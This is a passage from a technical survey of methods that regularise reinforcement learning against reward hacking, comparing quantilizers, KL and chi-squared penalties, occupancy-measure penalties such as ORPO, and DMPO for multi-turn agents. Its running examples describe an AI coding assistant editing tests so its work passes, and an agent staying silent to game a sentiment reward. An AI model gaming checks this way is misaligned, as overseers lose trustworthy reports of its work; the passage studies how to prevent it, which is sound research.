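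Dai and colleagues' method modifies the value function, which estimates the total future reward after each token. It replaces the usual estimate for an unsupported token with the lowest possible value, $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\min}$ is the smallest reward, so training steers the policy away from that token. If a policy uses only supported tokens, the values of those tokens are unchanged. They prove that the policy keeps improving until it is the best one within the support. They contrast this with a KL penalty, which also constrains the policy where the reward model is reliable.

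A limit on support doesn't restrict how often the policy takes a supported action. If the training data contains some test edits, the limit allows the coding assistant to edit the test every time. A standard language model also gives every token some probability, so in practice the limit needs a threshold below which a probability counts as zero. And a long response can be unlike anything in the data even if each of its tokens is supported.

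A quantilizer also limits how often the policy takes each action, relative to the reference policy. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper* (2015). A $q$-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward, keeps the best ones up to a total probability of $q$, and samples from these in their original proportions. Every action it keeps becomes $1/q$ times as likely. The expected amount of any harm the proxy leaves out is therefore at most $1/q$ times what the reference policy causes, or 10 times when $q = 0.1$.

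A 0.01-quantilizer could raise the probability of the disk-wiping response from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats and its chi-squared divergence is 99. In the disk-wiping example, a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats allowed a probability ten times the quantilizer's maximum.

According to the forum post *When to use quantilization*, no policy with the same cap on the density ratio earns more proxy reward than a quantilizer. This makes quantilizers the best choice when all we know about the hidden harm is that the reference policy causes little of it. But the cap doesn't favour good behaviour over hacks. The assistant's reference policy writes four correct fixes, four wrong fixes and one test edit in every nine responses. If test edits score slightly higher than correct fixes, a quantilizer with $q = 1/9$ always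 edits the test. The guarantee still holds, because it allows up to nine times the reference rate of one in nine, which is 100%.

The caps multiply over several decisions. An assistant that quantilizes each turn with $q = 0.5$ can make a particular 50-turn session $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) times as likely. MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. To keep the ratio for a whole session below 100 with equal caps, each turn's cap must be about 1.096, which leaves almost no room for improvement on any one turn. A developer could instead apply a single cap to the session, for example by having the reference policy run 100 sessions in separate copies of the repository and keeping the one with the highest score. This makes no session more than 100 times as likely, but it takes 100 times as much computing.

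### How each penalty grows with the number of turns

With full-history states, KL adds up over the turns of a session, while chi-squared averages the product of the turns' density ratios. If the turns are independent, that average is the product of the averages for each turn, which gives

$$1 + \chi^2_{\text{session}} = \prod_{t}\left(1 + \chi^2_t\right).$$

Suppose the assistant makes a separate choice on each turn, and training raises the probability of the rarer option from 10% to about 19.5%. The chi-squared divergence is then 0.1 per turn. The last column shows the ratio for a session in which the assistant picks the rarer option every time.

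| Turns | KL | Chi-squared | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.59 | 790 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 116 | $3 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 200 | 8.1 | $1.9 \times 10^{8}$ | $9 \times 10^{57}$ |

Chi-squared grows to about 116 after 50 turns, so some reward with unit variance could fall by $\sqrt{116} \approx 10.8$ standard deviations. That reward would have to depend on all 50 choices together in a particular way, which may be unrealistic, but the guarantee in Theorem 5.1 must cover it. If we treat the session as a single action and $r = 0.8$, the bound is positive only if the proxy reward rises by at least 6.5 standard deviations.

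Discounting may not be enough to control this growth. With each turn, the weight in the occupancy measure shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$, while the average ratio grows by a factor of $1 + \chi^2_t$. With $\gamma = 0.98$ and a divergence of 0.1 on every turn, the product of the two factors is 1.078, so the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is infinite if sessions have no maximum length. For such sessions, it is finite only if the divergence per turn stays below $1/\gamma - 1$, or about 0.02.

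Chi-squared is also hard to estimate from samples. In the 50-turn example, the average ratio is 117, but a typical session has a ratio of about 7.5. More than half of the average comes from the 1.1% of sessions in which the assistant picks the rarer option at least 17 times. A sample of a few dozen sessions will usually include none of these, so the estimate will be much too low.

The choice of state therefore matters more for chi-squared than for KL. In the data-deletion example, in which training raised the chance of deletion from 0.1% to 1% per turn, the chi-squared divergence over 50 turns is 2.64 for the full history and 2.58 for a merged state that records only whether the data is gone. If the assistant's wording also shifts, independently of the deletion, by a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 per turn, the full-history value rises to about 426 and the merged value stays at 2.58. The change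 in wording multiplies the contribution of everything else to chi-squared, whereas it would add a fixed amount to a KL penalty.

Two other options avoid the rapid growth but weaken the protection. The first is to add up the chi-squared divergences of the individual turns, which gives 5 for the 50-turn example, but Theorem 5.1 doesn't cover that sum. The second is to penalise $\log(1 + \chi^2)$, which adds over independent turns and comes to 4.8. It ranks policies in the same order as chi-squared but penalises large departures much less. For long agent sessions, the theory supports chi-squared mainly when the developer can define a merged state that leaves out harmless variation.

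### When the reference policy is itself an imitation

All these penalties rely on the reference policy being safe to stay near. In practice, it is an imperfect model of people's behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to such a model in KL and still do things that the people being modelled would never do.

Part of the problem is that KL divergences, unlike distances, don't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a person never takes some action, the imitation takes it one time in a thousand, and the trained policy matches the imitation. The policy's KL divergence from the imitation is zero, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite. Training an imitation makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{person} \parallel \text{imitation})$ small, but this does little to discourage the imitation from giving small probabilities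 to actions that the person never takes.

The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that assigns a weight to every computable explanation of the person's behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. When an unprecedented event occurs, its prediction of the person's reaction is uncertain. In one of the explanations, the person behaves normally until the event and then starts pursuing the reward regardless of the consequences. If describing that switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits of program, the explanation keeps a weight of roughly $2^{-\Delta}$. A policy that makes the switch has a KL divergence of at most about $0.69\,\Delta$ nats from the imitator. For 30 bits, the bound is about 21 nats.

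The policy adds this much KL divergence only once, when it switches behaviour. After the switch, the imitator predicts the new behaviour increasingly well, so continuing it adds almost no further divergence, however long the session lasts. More training data hardly helps, because it only makes the remaining unprecedented events more complicated to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

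They looked for the same pattern in a real language model. The base version of Mixtral played a student and also served as the reference policy for an agent that played the teacher. The agent's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by a small sentiment model. An architecture built for the experiment kept the total KL divergence over a 256-token episode within a budget of 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

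With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the reference policy assigned high probability to further silence. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. Ten nats corresponds to a probability ratio of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's transcripts better than the agent's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

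They also lengthened the conversations while keeping the total KL budget fixed, which lowered the KL divergence per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. They conclude that developers should look at the total KL divergence rather than the amount per token, which supports summing the penalty over a session instead of averaging it.

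Chi-squared would penalise a sudden switch much more heavily than KL does. Turning an event with a probability of $e^{-10}$ into a certainty gives a KL divergence of 10 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 22,000. But chi-squared wouldn't correct the imitation's own mistakes, because a policy that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence under both measures. Total variation distance, which measures the difference between probabilities instead of their ratio, is worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference policy copies the person perfectly.

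As a remedy, they propose a more cautious reference policy, built from a set of plausible models of the person. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. If the correct model is in the set, the KL divergence from this reference policy is at least as large as the divergence from the person, so the penalty can't be too small. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, the system asks for help with probability equal to the shortfall. Nobody knows how to compute this reference policy for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a simple ensemble of models where mistakes could be catastrophic.

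They acknowledge that their idealised imitator is unrealistic and that the experiment tests only part of the argument. The theorem would require the agent's silence to be simple because it was optimal. The silence was simple and probably optimal, but it was not simple for that reason. The experiment does show that a language model can assign high probability to a strange pattern once the pattern has begun.

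In a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that staying near human behaviour works only until we want an AI system to do something that people can't. Cohen and colleagues concede that their approach could limit superhuman performance. Another commenter replied that if we can extend past rewards to a new situation, we can probably extend our idea of normal behaviour to it too, so imitation may be no more limited than reinforcement learning. The counterargument was that rewards extend further, because we can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if no person would have tried the steps towards it.

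A further comment compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that fool a classifier, and suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales. A session would have to look normal both token by token and in a short summary. A summary is a kind of merged state, so this would combine an action penalty with an occupancy penalty. The commenter wasn't sure that strange behaviour would produce improbable summaries, and the idea would need testing. A comment in another discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, gives a reason to try it. The commenter's intuition is that KL mostly keeps individual sentences natural, so a model could write fluent paragraphs that lead step by step to blatant reward hacking.

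## Estimating occupancy divergence and the experiments in simulated environments

A training program can compute an action penalty from the two policies' outputs, but it usually has to estimate an occupancy penalty from samples. Laidlaw and colleagues made the estimate with an extra network. In four simulated environments, their occupancy penalties mostly preserved more true reward than action penalties did. But the estimates become unreliable when the two policies rarely visit the same states. Even an exact occupancy penalty can favour a hack over the behaviour the designer wants if the reference policy rarely does either.

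### Learning the ratio with a discriminator

In the tampering example, we worked out the occupancy measures by hand because there were only two states. The flow equation gives one linear equation per state, so solving it requires a list of all the states and the probability of every transition. A traffic simulator has a continuous range of car positions and speeds, and it generates the next state without giving its probability. Counting visits to each state doesn't help, because two runs almost never reach exactly the same state.

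A language model with full-history states avoids this problem because its occupancy ratio is a product of known action probabilities. For merged states and most simulators, the program must find the ratio another way.

Laidlaw and colleagues borrow a method from imitation learning. They train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the trained policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. It outputs a number $d(s,a)$ for each pair, and its training minimises

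$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-d(s,a)}\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\left(1+e^{d(s,a)}\right)\right].$$

The first term falls when $d$ is high on the trained policy's samples, and the second falls when $d$ is low on the reference policy's samples. A single state-action pair contributes $\mu_\pi \log(1+e^{-d}) + \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\log(1+e^{d})$. Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives

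$$e^{d(s,a)} = \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

A perfect discriminator's output is therefore the log-ratio of the occupancy measures. In the tampering example, the trained policy spends 49.5% of its discounted time with tampered tests and the reference policy 4.7%. Given equal numbers of samples from each, a sample with tampered tests has a 91% chance of coming from the trained policy. The discriminator only has to learn this probability, which determines the occupancy ratio of 10.6.

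Laidlaw and colleagues checked the estimates for one policy in the insulin-dosing environment and found them close to the correct log-ratios. They had trained that policy with an occupancy penalty, so it probably overlapped well with the reference policy.

### One round of the algorithm

Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) alternates between training the discriminator and training the policy. Each round has five steps:

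1. Run the trained policy and the reference policy for the same number of episodes.
2. Train the discriminator on the two sets of samples.
3. Estimate the chi-squared divergence by averaging $e^{d(s,a)} - 1$ over the trained policy's samples.
4. Subtract a penalty from the proxy reward at every step.
5. Update the policy with PPO, using the adjusted rewards.

The adjusted reward is

$$R'(s,a) = \tilde R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\widehat{\chi^2}}}\, e^{d(s,a)},$$

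where $\widehat{\chi^2}$ is the estimate from step 3. This form comes from differentiating the objective based on Theorem 5.1. If the policy spends slightly more time on a pair, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ rises at a rate of the pair's ratio divided by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Charging that amount as a negative reward makes an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm follow the gradient of the penalty. For an occupancy KL penalty, the program subtracts $\lambda\, d(s,a)$ instead.

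In the tampering example, the chi-squared divergence is 4.61. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a perfect discriminator, the program would subtract these amounts:

| State and action | Log-ratio | Ratio | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests intact, edit the code | −0.65 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Tests intact, edit the test | 2.36 | 10.6 | 0.49 |
| Tests tampered with, any action | 2.36 | 10.6 | 0.49 |

The assistant loses 0.49 in reward on the turn when it edits the test and on every later turn. PPO credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so it attributes all of these losses to the test edit. An action penalty would penalise only the edit itself.

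### When the policies barely overlap

The discriminator's output equals the log-ratio only with unlimited data. If the trained policy's samples look nothing like the reference policy's, the discriminator can keep lowering its loss by raising $d$ on one set and lowering it on the other, so its output depends on how long it trains rather than on the true ratio. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates this with two-dimensional Gaussians whose means differ by 3 in each coordinate. A classifier's log-ratios were visibly wrong even though the KL divergence between the two distributions is only 9 nats.

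Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments, it appeared once the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. The classifier could be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate the ratio badly, because a 99.9% probability that a state came from one policy implies a very different ratio from a 99.9999% probability. Collecting more data is an inefficient remedy; in one of their examples, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

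This limits how useful a discriminator would be on a language model's transcripts. In the earlier example, a slight change of phrasing totalled 150 nats over a fifty-turn session. A discriminator that read the whole text could separate the two models by phrasing alone, and its output would then estimate the ratio poorly. A merged state that leaves out the wording makes the ratio easier to estimate and the penalty more selective.

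Rhodes and colleagues address this by building a chain of intermediate datasets between the two distributions, estimating the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiplying the ratios. More recent methods still have trouble with poor overlap. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) warns that its estimates may fail when the distributions share little support, and suggests checking histograms for overlap.

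Discriminator errors matter more for chi-squared than for KL. If the true log-ratio is 10 and the discriminator outputs 5, the KL penalty on that pair is half what it should be. The chi-squared penalty uses a ratio of 148 instead of 22,026, so it loses almost all of its extra protection over KL.

Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator in the original ORPO code was undertrained. It made this kind of error, so the trained policies still visited states that the reference policy rarely or never reached. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced those visits in some tasks. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, they saw no such states and the discriminator's outputs stayed small. They could not tell whether this was because the network had failed to learn about rare events, and they leave the problem open.

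They also prove an upper bound on the estimation error that shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many samples. The bound is on the average error over the reference policy's behaviour, so it gives little weight to states that a hacking policy visits and the reference policy doesn't.

Laidlaw and colleagues guarded against extreme outputs by clipping the amount that the discriminator could add to or subtract from the reward, because training without clipping ended in numerical errors. Making the clipping limit ten times larger or smaller changed the results little. When estimating chi-squared, they also discarded the highest and lowest 1% of values.

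Discarding the highest values makes the estimate more stable but can bias it badly. In the earlier 50-turn example, trimming 1% from each end would reduce the average session ratio from 117 to about 52, even if every individual ratio were exact.

### Four simulators and one language model

Laidlaw and colleagues tested six penalties, using either KL or chi-squared to compare actions, states, or state-action pairs. In the simulators, they tried seven coefficients for each chi-squared penalty and 13 or 14 for each KL penalty, and trained every combination with five random seeds. For each penalty, they reported the median true reward at the best coefficient. They tuned the other training settings so that reward hacking would occur without a penalty.

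Each simulator had its own reference policy:

| Task | Reference policy | How the proxy differs from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Imitates a standard model of human driving | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes |
| Pandemic | Imitates real and hand-written lockdown strategies | Leaves out the political cost of restrictions |
| Insulin dosing | Imitates a conventional insulin controller | Prioritises the cost of insulin over the patient's health |
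| Tomatoes | Trained on the true reward, then made to act randomly 10% of the time | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered |

The insulin task shows how small changes in action can add up. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step saves money and stays close to the reference policy's action distribution. But the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range, which changes the occupancy measure.

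The table gives the true rewards, with traffic and insulin in thousands. Higher is better throughout.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
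| State chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| State-action chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in every task. The state-action occupancy penalty beat the action penalty with the same divergence in all eight comparisons. The difference was largest in the insulin task, where the policy trained with the best action penalty did slightly worse than the reference policy. The state-action chi-squared penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

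Most of the insulin improvement came from changing what the penalty compares. Switching from action KL to state-action KL raised the true reward by 24,500, and switching from there to chi-squared added only 1,300. The choice of divergence mattered more in the tomato task, although Laidlaw and colleagues' main table understates how well the KL penalties did there. In their full results, the best KL medians were 7.62 for states and 7.32 for state-action pairs, still clearly behind chi-squared.

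State-only penalties were less dependable. In traffic, state chi-squared barely improved on the reference policy and did much worse than action chi-squared. State KL had a good median, but its standard deviation across seeds was 22,600, so at least one seed must have failed badly. One possible reason is that the guarantee for state-only occupancy requires rewards that don't depend on the action, while the traffic rewards Liu and colleagues list include acceleration. But in the pandemic task, state-only penalties did best, and KL did better than chi-squared.

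In the pandemic task, the best penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward. In the tomato task, the chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures did better than training on the true reward, so the true-reward result is not a strict upper limit.

### How much depends on the coefficient

Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best coefficients, which a developer couldn't do. A more practical question is how many of the coefficients they tried gave a median true reward above the reference policy's, which we can answer from their full results.

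| Task | Action KL | State-action KL | Action chi-squared | State-action chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 6 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Pandemic | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 0 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Insulin | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Tomatoes | 11 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

These counts depend on which coefficients the researchers tried, especially for KL, where they had less theory to guide their choice. For chi-squared, the occupancy penalty worked at least as often as the action penalty in every task, so its advantage doesn't come only from one lucky setting. A developer could still easily miss the useful range. For insulin, state-action chi-squared worked at coefficients from 0.005 to 0.025, but at 0.0025 the true reward was −93,300, below the reference policy's.

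A very large coefficient was not safe either. At 0.05, the largest value tested for chi-squared, the insulin result was −113,300. This value is the limit for very weak proxies. With an exact penalty of this size, no policy can score higher than the reference policy, so training should have ended near −72,600.

Errors in the discriminator could explain the shortfall, because a large coefficient makes the policy respond more to those errors than to the proxy. They are probably not the whole explanation, because policies trained with strong action KL penalties, which need no discriminator, also ended below the reference policy, at −73,400 to −88,600 for the three largest coefficients. Policies trained with state-action KL fell further, to as low as −127,300.

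### A second difference between the penalties

The comparison may not isolate the effect of occupancy measures, because the two penalties may also enter training differently. Laidlaw and colleagues say the action penalty can be added to the PPO loss, whereas ORPO puts the occupancy penalty in the reward. As with token-level losses, a penalty in the loss omits the part of the gradient that accounts for how earlier actions change later states.

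If the simulator runs put the action penalty in the loss, the insulin policy had no incentive to avoid small dose reductions that lead to states where the two policies act differently.

Averaging the action KL instead of summing it can't explain the results in the same way, because the researchers tried a wide range of coefficients. For insulin, the true reward never exceeded the reference policy's, even when the action KL coefficient was increased fortyfold, from 0.015 to 0.6.

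A fairer comparison, which the paper does not report, would put the action log-ratio in the reward and credit each action with the penalties that follow it. The paper's results support ORPO over an action penalty in the loss, but part of ORPO's advantage could come from better credit assignment.

### The language-model task

In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The proxy reward came from a 70-million-parameter reward model, and the true reward came from a stronger model with 8 billion parameters. They did not train a policy on the larger model's scores because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. Since action and occupancy penalties coincide in this task, they compared only the two divergences.

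The true reward was 16.37 for the reference policy, 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared. The difference of 0.13 between the two penalties is about half the standard deviation across the KL seeds (0.27), but chi-squared was more consistent across seeds. GPT-4o-mini also compared the trained models' responses with the reference policy's. The median win rate was 52.8% with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL. The chi-squared seeds ranged from 52.0% to 54.0%, while one KL seed won 11.9% of comparisons.

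Chi-squared also worked across a wider range of coefficients than KL. It beat the reference policy at five of the nine values tested, from 0.0008 to 0.08. KL beat it at two, 0.025 and 0.08, and its true reward dropped to 12.73 at the next smaller value.

However, the experiment did not test the KL penalty in the usual RLHF objective. With $u = \pi(a \mid s)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)$ for a sampled response, the paper gives these terms, which the researchers added to the PPO loss:

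$$\text{KL: } \lambda\left(\log u + \frac{1}{u} - 1\right), \qquad \text{chi-squared: } \lambda\left(u + \frac{1}{u} - 2\right).$$

Both have the correct average value, but their gradients differ from those of the intended penalties. The first is $k_3$ in the loss, which gives the gradient of the forward KL. Differentiating the second in the same way on fresh samples gives the gradient of the forward KL plus half the gradient of chi-squared. The experiment therefore compared forward KL with a mixture of forward KL and chi-squared.

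Forward KL gives a particularly small penalty when rare behaviour becomes common. If training raises a response's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, the intended KL is 0.082 nats and the forward KL is 0.010. The result is good evidence that adding chi-squared helps when $k_3$ is in the loss, but weaker evidence that chi-squared would beat a correctly implemented KL penalty.

### When good behaviour is as unusual as the hack

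An occupancy ratio measures how unusual a state is for the reference policy, but not whether the state is good. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests whether this matters in four gridworlds, which are small simulated environments where an agent moves between squares.

For each gridworld, Opryshko and colleagues trained three policies. They trained the frozen policy in a safe version without the opportunity to hack, and used it as the reference. They then trained the hacking policy on the observed reward and the oracle policy on the true reward. They asked whether any coefficient $\lambda$ would make the oracle policy score higher than both others on an ORPO-style objective, the observed return minus $\lambda$ times the occupancy divergence from the frozen policy.

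Let $G_O$ and $G_H$ be the gains in observed return of the oracle and hacking policies over the frozen policy, and $D_O$ and $D_H$ their divergences from it. The oracle beats the frozen policy if $\lambda < G_O/D_O$. If the hack has the larger divergence, the oracle beats it when

$$\lambda > \frac{G_H - G_O}{D_H - D_O}.$$

When the hack earns more observed reward, as it usually does, we can combine these conditions into one. A suitable coefficient exists only if

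$$\frac{G_O}{D_O} > \frac{G_H}{D_H}.$$

The desired behaviour must therefore earn more observed reward per unit of divergence than the hack.

Suppose the coding assistant can solve a difficult task by writing a new module or by editing the test. The module raises the observed return by 1 and the edit by 1.2. Training would make the assistant do one or the other every time, so the KL divergence is the logarithm of one over the reference policy's probability of that choice.

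| Reference writes the module | Reference edits the test | KL, module | KL, test edit | Coefficients that favour the module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 0.087 to 0.217 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 6.9 | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 6.9 | 4.6 | None |

In the last two rows, a small coefficient favours the hack and a large one favours staying with the reference policy. Estimating the occupancy measures exactly wouldn't help, because the penalty itself ranks the policies wrongly.

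Opryshko and colleagues repeated their test with ten seeds, both KL and the square root of chi-squared, and two ways of turning the learned action values into policies. Softmax gave higher-valued actions higher probabilities, while $\epsilon$-greedy chose the highest-valued action but had a 5% chance of picking an action at random instead. The table gives the percentage of seeds for which at least one coefficient worked.

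| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, root chi-squared | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| $\epsilon$-greedy, root chi-squared | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| $\epsilon$-greedy, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In 118 of the 160 cases, no coefficient worked. In the rest, the coefficient that worked could differ between seeds, so a single setting might not have worked for all seeds.

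Regularisation failed every time in Rocks and Diamonds, a gridworld where the agent earns 1 per step for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock, but a switch changes the observed reward for rocks to 10. To deter a hack that earns ten times as much as the desired behaviour, the hack's divergence must be more than ten times as large. If the reference policy shows the desired behaviour one time in ten, KL meets this condition only when the hack is rarer than one in ten billion, while the square root of chi-squared meets it when the hack is rarer than about one in 900. Chi-squared therefore has an advantage in principle, but the test results were mixed.

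The test is narrower than a training experiment because Opryshko and colleagues compared only three policies in each case and did not train any with ORPO. ORPO could still find a policy between the frozen and oracle policies that improves the true reward. Theorem 5.1 guarantees an improvement under certain conditions, not necessarily the best possible policy. But a coefficient that ranks these three policies correctly might still favour a different hack.

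The choice of reference policy may explain why ORPO did so well in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato experiments, while results in the similar Tomato Watering gridworld mostly failed this test. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their reference policy on the true reward and then added random actions, so the desired behaviour was already common. The frozen policy learned in a different version of the environment, and Opryshko and colleagues note that such policies transfer imperfectly. The two studies also differed in their hacks and research questions, so they don't contradict each other.

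Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering the agent's training experiences instead of penalising distance from a reference policy. When the agent observes a surprising reward, their method trains one copy of the agent with that experience and another without it. It then scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. On the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method's true performance was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary reinforcement learning.

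The method still needs an initial sample of trusted behaviour without hacking. In five of the seven tasks, simply freezing a reward model trained on that data worked as well as training on the true reward. In Tomato Watering, the method prevented hacking only when its simulator tracked which tomatoes really had water.

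## Regularisation in the training of language-model agents

Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization (DMPO) starts from an occupancy penalty, but its final loss is an action penalty that gives early turns more weight. Other methods for training agents use an ordinary KL penalty on actions or none. Experiments from 2026 give conflicting results on whether a KL penalty keeps long training runs stable, and they do not measure whether it prevents reward hacking.

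### From an occupancy penalty to weights on turns

DPO treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward, which is correct up to a term, $\beta \log Z(s)$, that depends only on the state. Two responses to the same prompt share this term, so it cancels when the loss compares them. Shi and colleagues point out that two agent sessions pass through different states, so the terms for individual turns don't cancel.

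Their solution is to penalise the KL divergence between occupancy measures. The best occupancy measure then has the form

$$\mu^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\,e^{R(s,a)/\beta},$$

with a single constant $Z$ for every state and action. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\mu^*(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)} + \beta\log Z.$$

The loss compares the total discounted rewards of a preferred session and a rejected one. A longer session's total includes the constant more times, so Shi and colleagues divide each total by the sum of the session's discount factors, $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$ for $T$ turns. The constant then cancels even when the sessions differ in length.

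With full-history states, the environment's probabilities cancel from the occupancy ratio. What remains at turn $t$ is the sum of the action log-ratios up to that turn. If $\ell_k$ is the action log-ratio on turn $k$, the session's score is

$$\beta\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\sum_{k=0}^{t}\ell_k \;=\; \beta\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} w_k\,\ell_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\gamma^k\,(1-\gamma^{T-k})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

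The weight $w_k$ comes from counting how often $\ell_k$ appears. It is part of the sum on turn $k$ and on every later turn, so its total weight before normalisation is $\gamma^k + \gamma^{k+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}$. For a five-turn session, the weights are:

| Turn | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma$ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
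| 4 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

When $\gamma$ is close to 0, only the first turn counts and the loss becomes single-turn DPO. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the weights decrease linearly from turn to turn, as they do in the undiscounted occupancy KL averaged over a session.

### An optimum that no policy may reach

The derivation assumes that some policy has the occupancy measure $\mu^*$. Shi and colleagues concede that this may not hold for an arbitrary reward, because each new state consists of the previous state, the action and the reply. They say that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in general, but that theirs is a good approximation and is exact in many cases.

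The problem can arise even when tools are deterministic. Suppose the coding assistant edits the code on its first turn and reports to the user on its second. The reference policy makes a correct edit 10% of the time, and the assistant receives a reward of 1 on the second turn if the code works. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula multiplies the occupancy of reports that follow a correct edit by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, relative to everything else. No policy can produce the resulting occupancy, because these reports would make up 45% of second turns although only 10% of first turns would contain a correct edit.

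If we split the same reward equally between the two turns, then under the formula correct edits make up 23% of first turns and the reports that follow them make up 23% of second turns. A policy can achieve both shares. Preferences between whole sessions don't determine how to divide the reward, so the loss may still be exact for some division.

### Occupancy regularisation or a reweighted action penalty

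DMPO in effect reweights an action penalty. Its loss uses only the two models' action probabilities on recorded sessions. It doesn't merge states, so a harmless change of command still affects the loss, and two different histories count as different even if they led to the same repository.

DPO can also handle whole sessions without an occupancy measure. If we treat a session as one long response, the normalising constant depends only on the task, which both sessions share, so it cancels. The loss then sums the action log-ratios with equal weights. For deterministic tools, this is the exact DPO loss for a penalty on the summed action KL. The two losses therefore differ in how much weight they give each turn.

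Shi and colleagues justify the occupancy penalty with an argument from imitation learning. An agent that imitates an expert's actions may make a mistake, reach a state missing from the expert's data, and then act almost at random. Matching the expert's occupancy measure would encourage it to return to states that the expert visits. But if the state is the full history, it will always include the mistake, so the agent can never return to one of the expert's states. The argument therefore applies only to merged states, which different histories can reach, such as the agent's position in a room or the contents of a repository.

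### Results on shopping, science and household tasks

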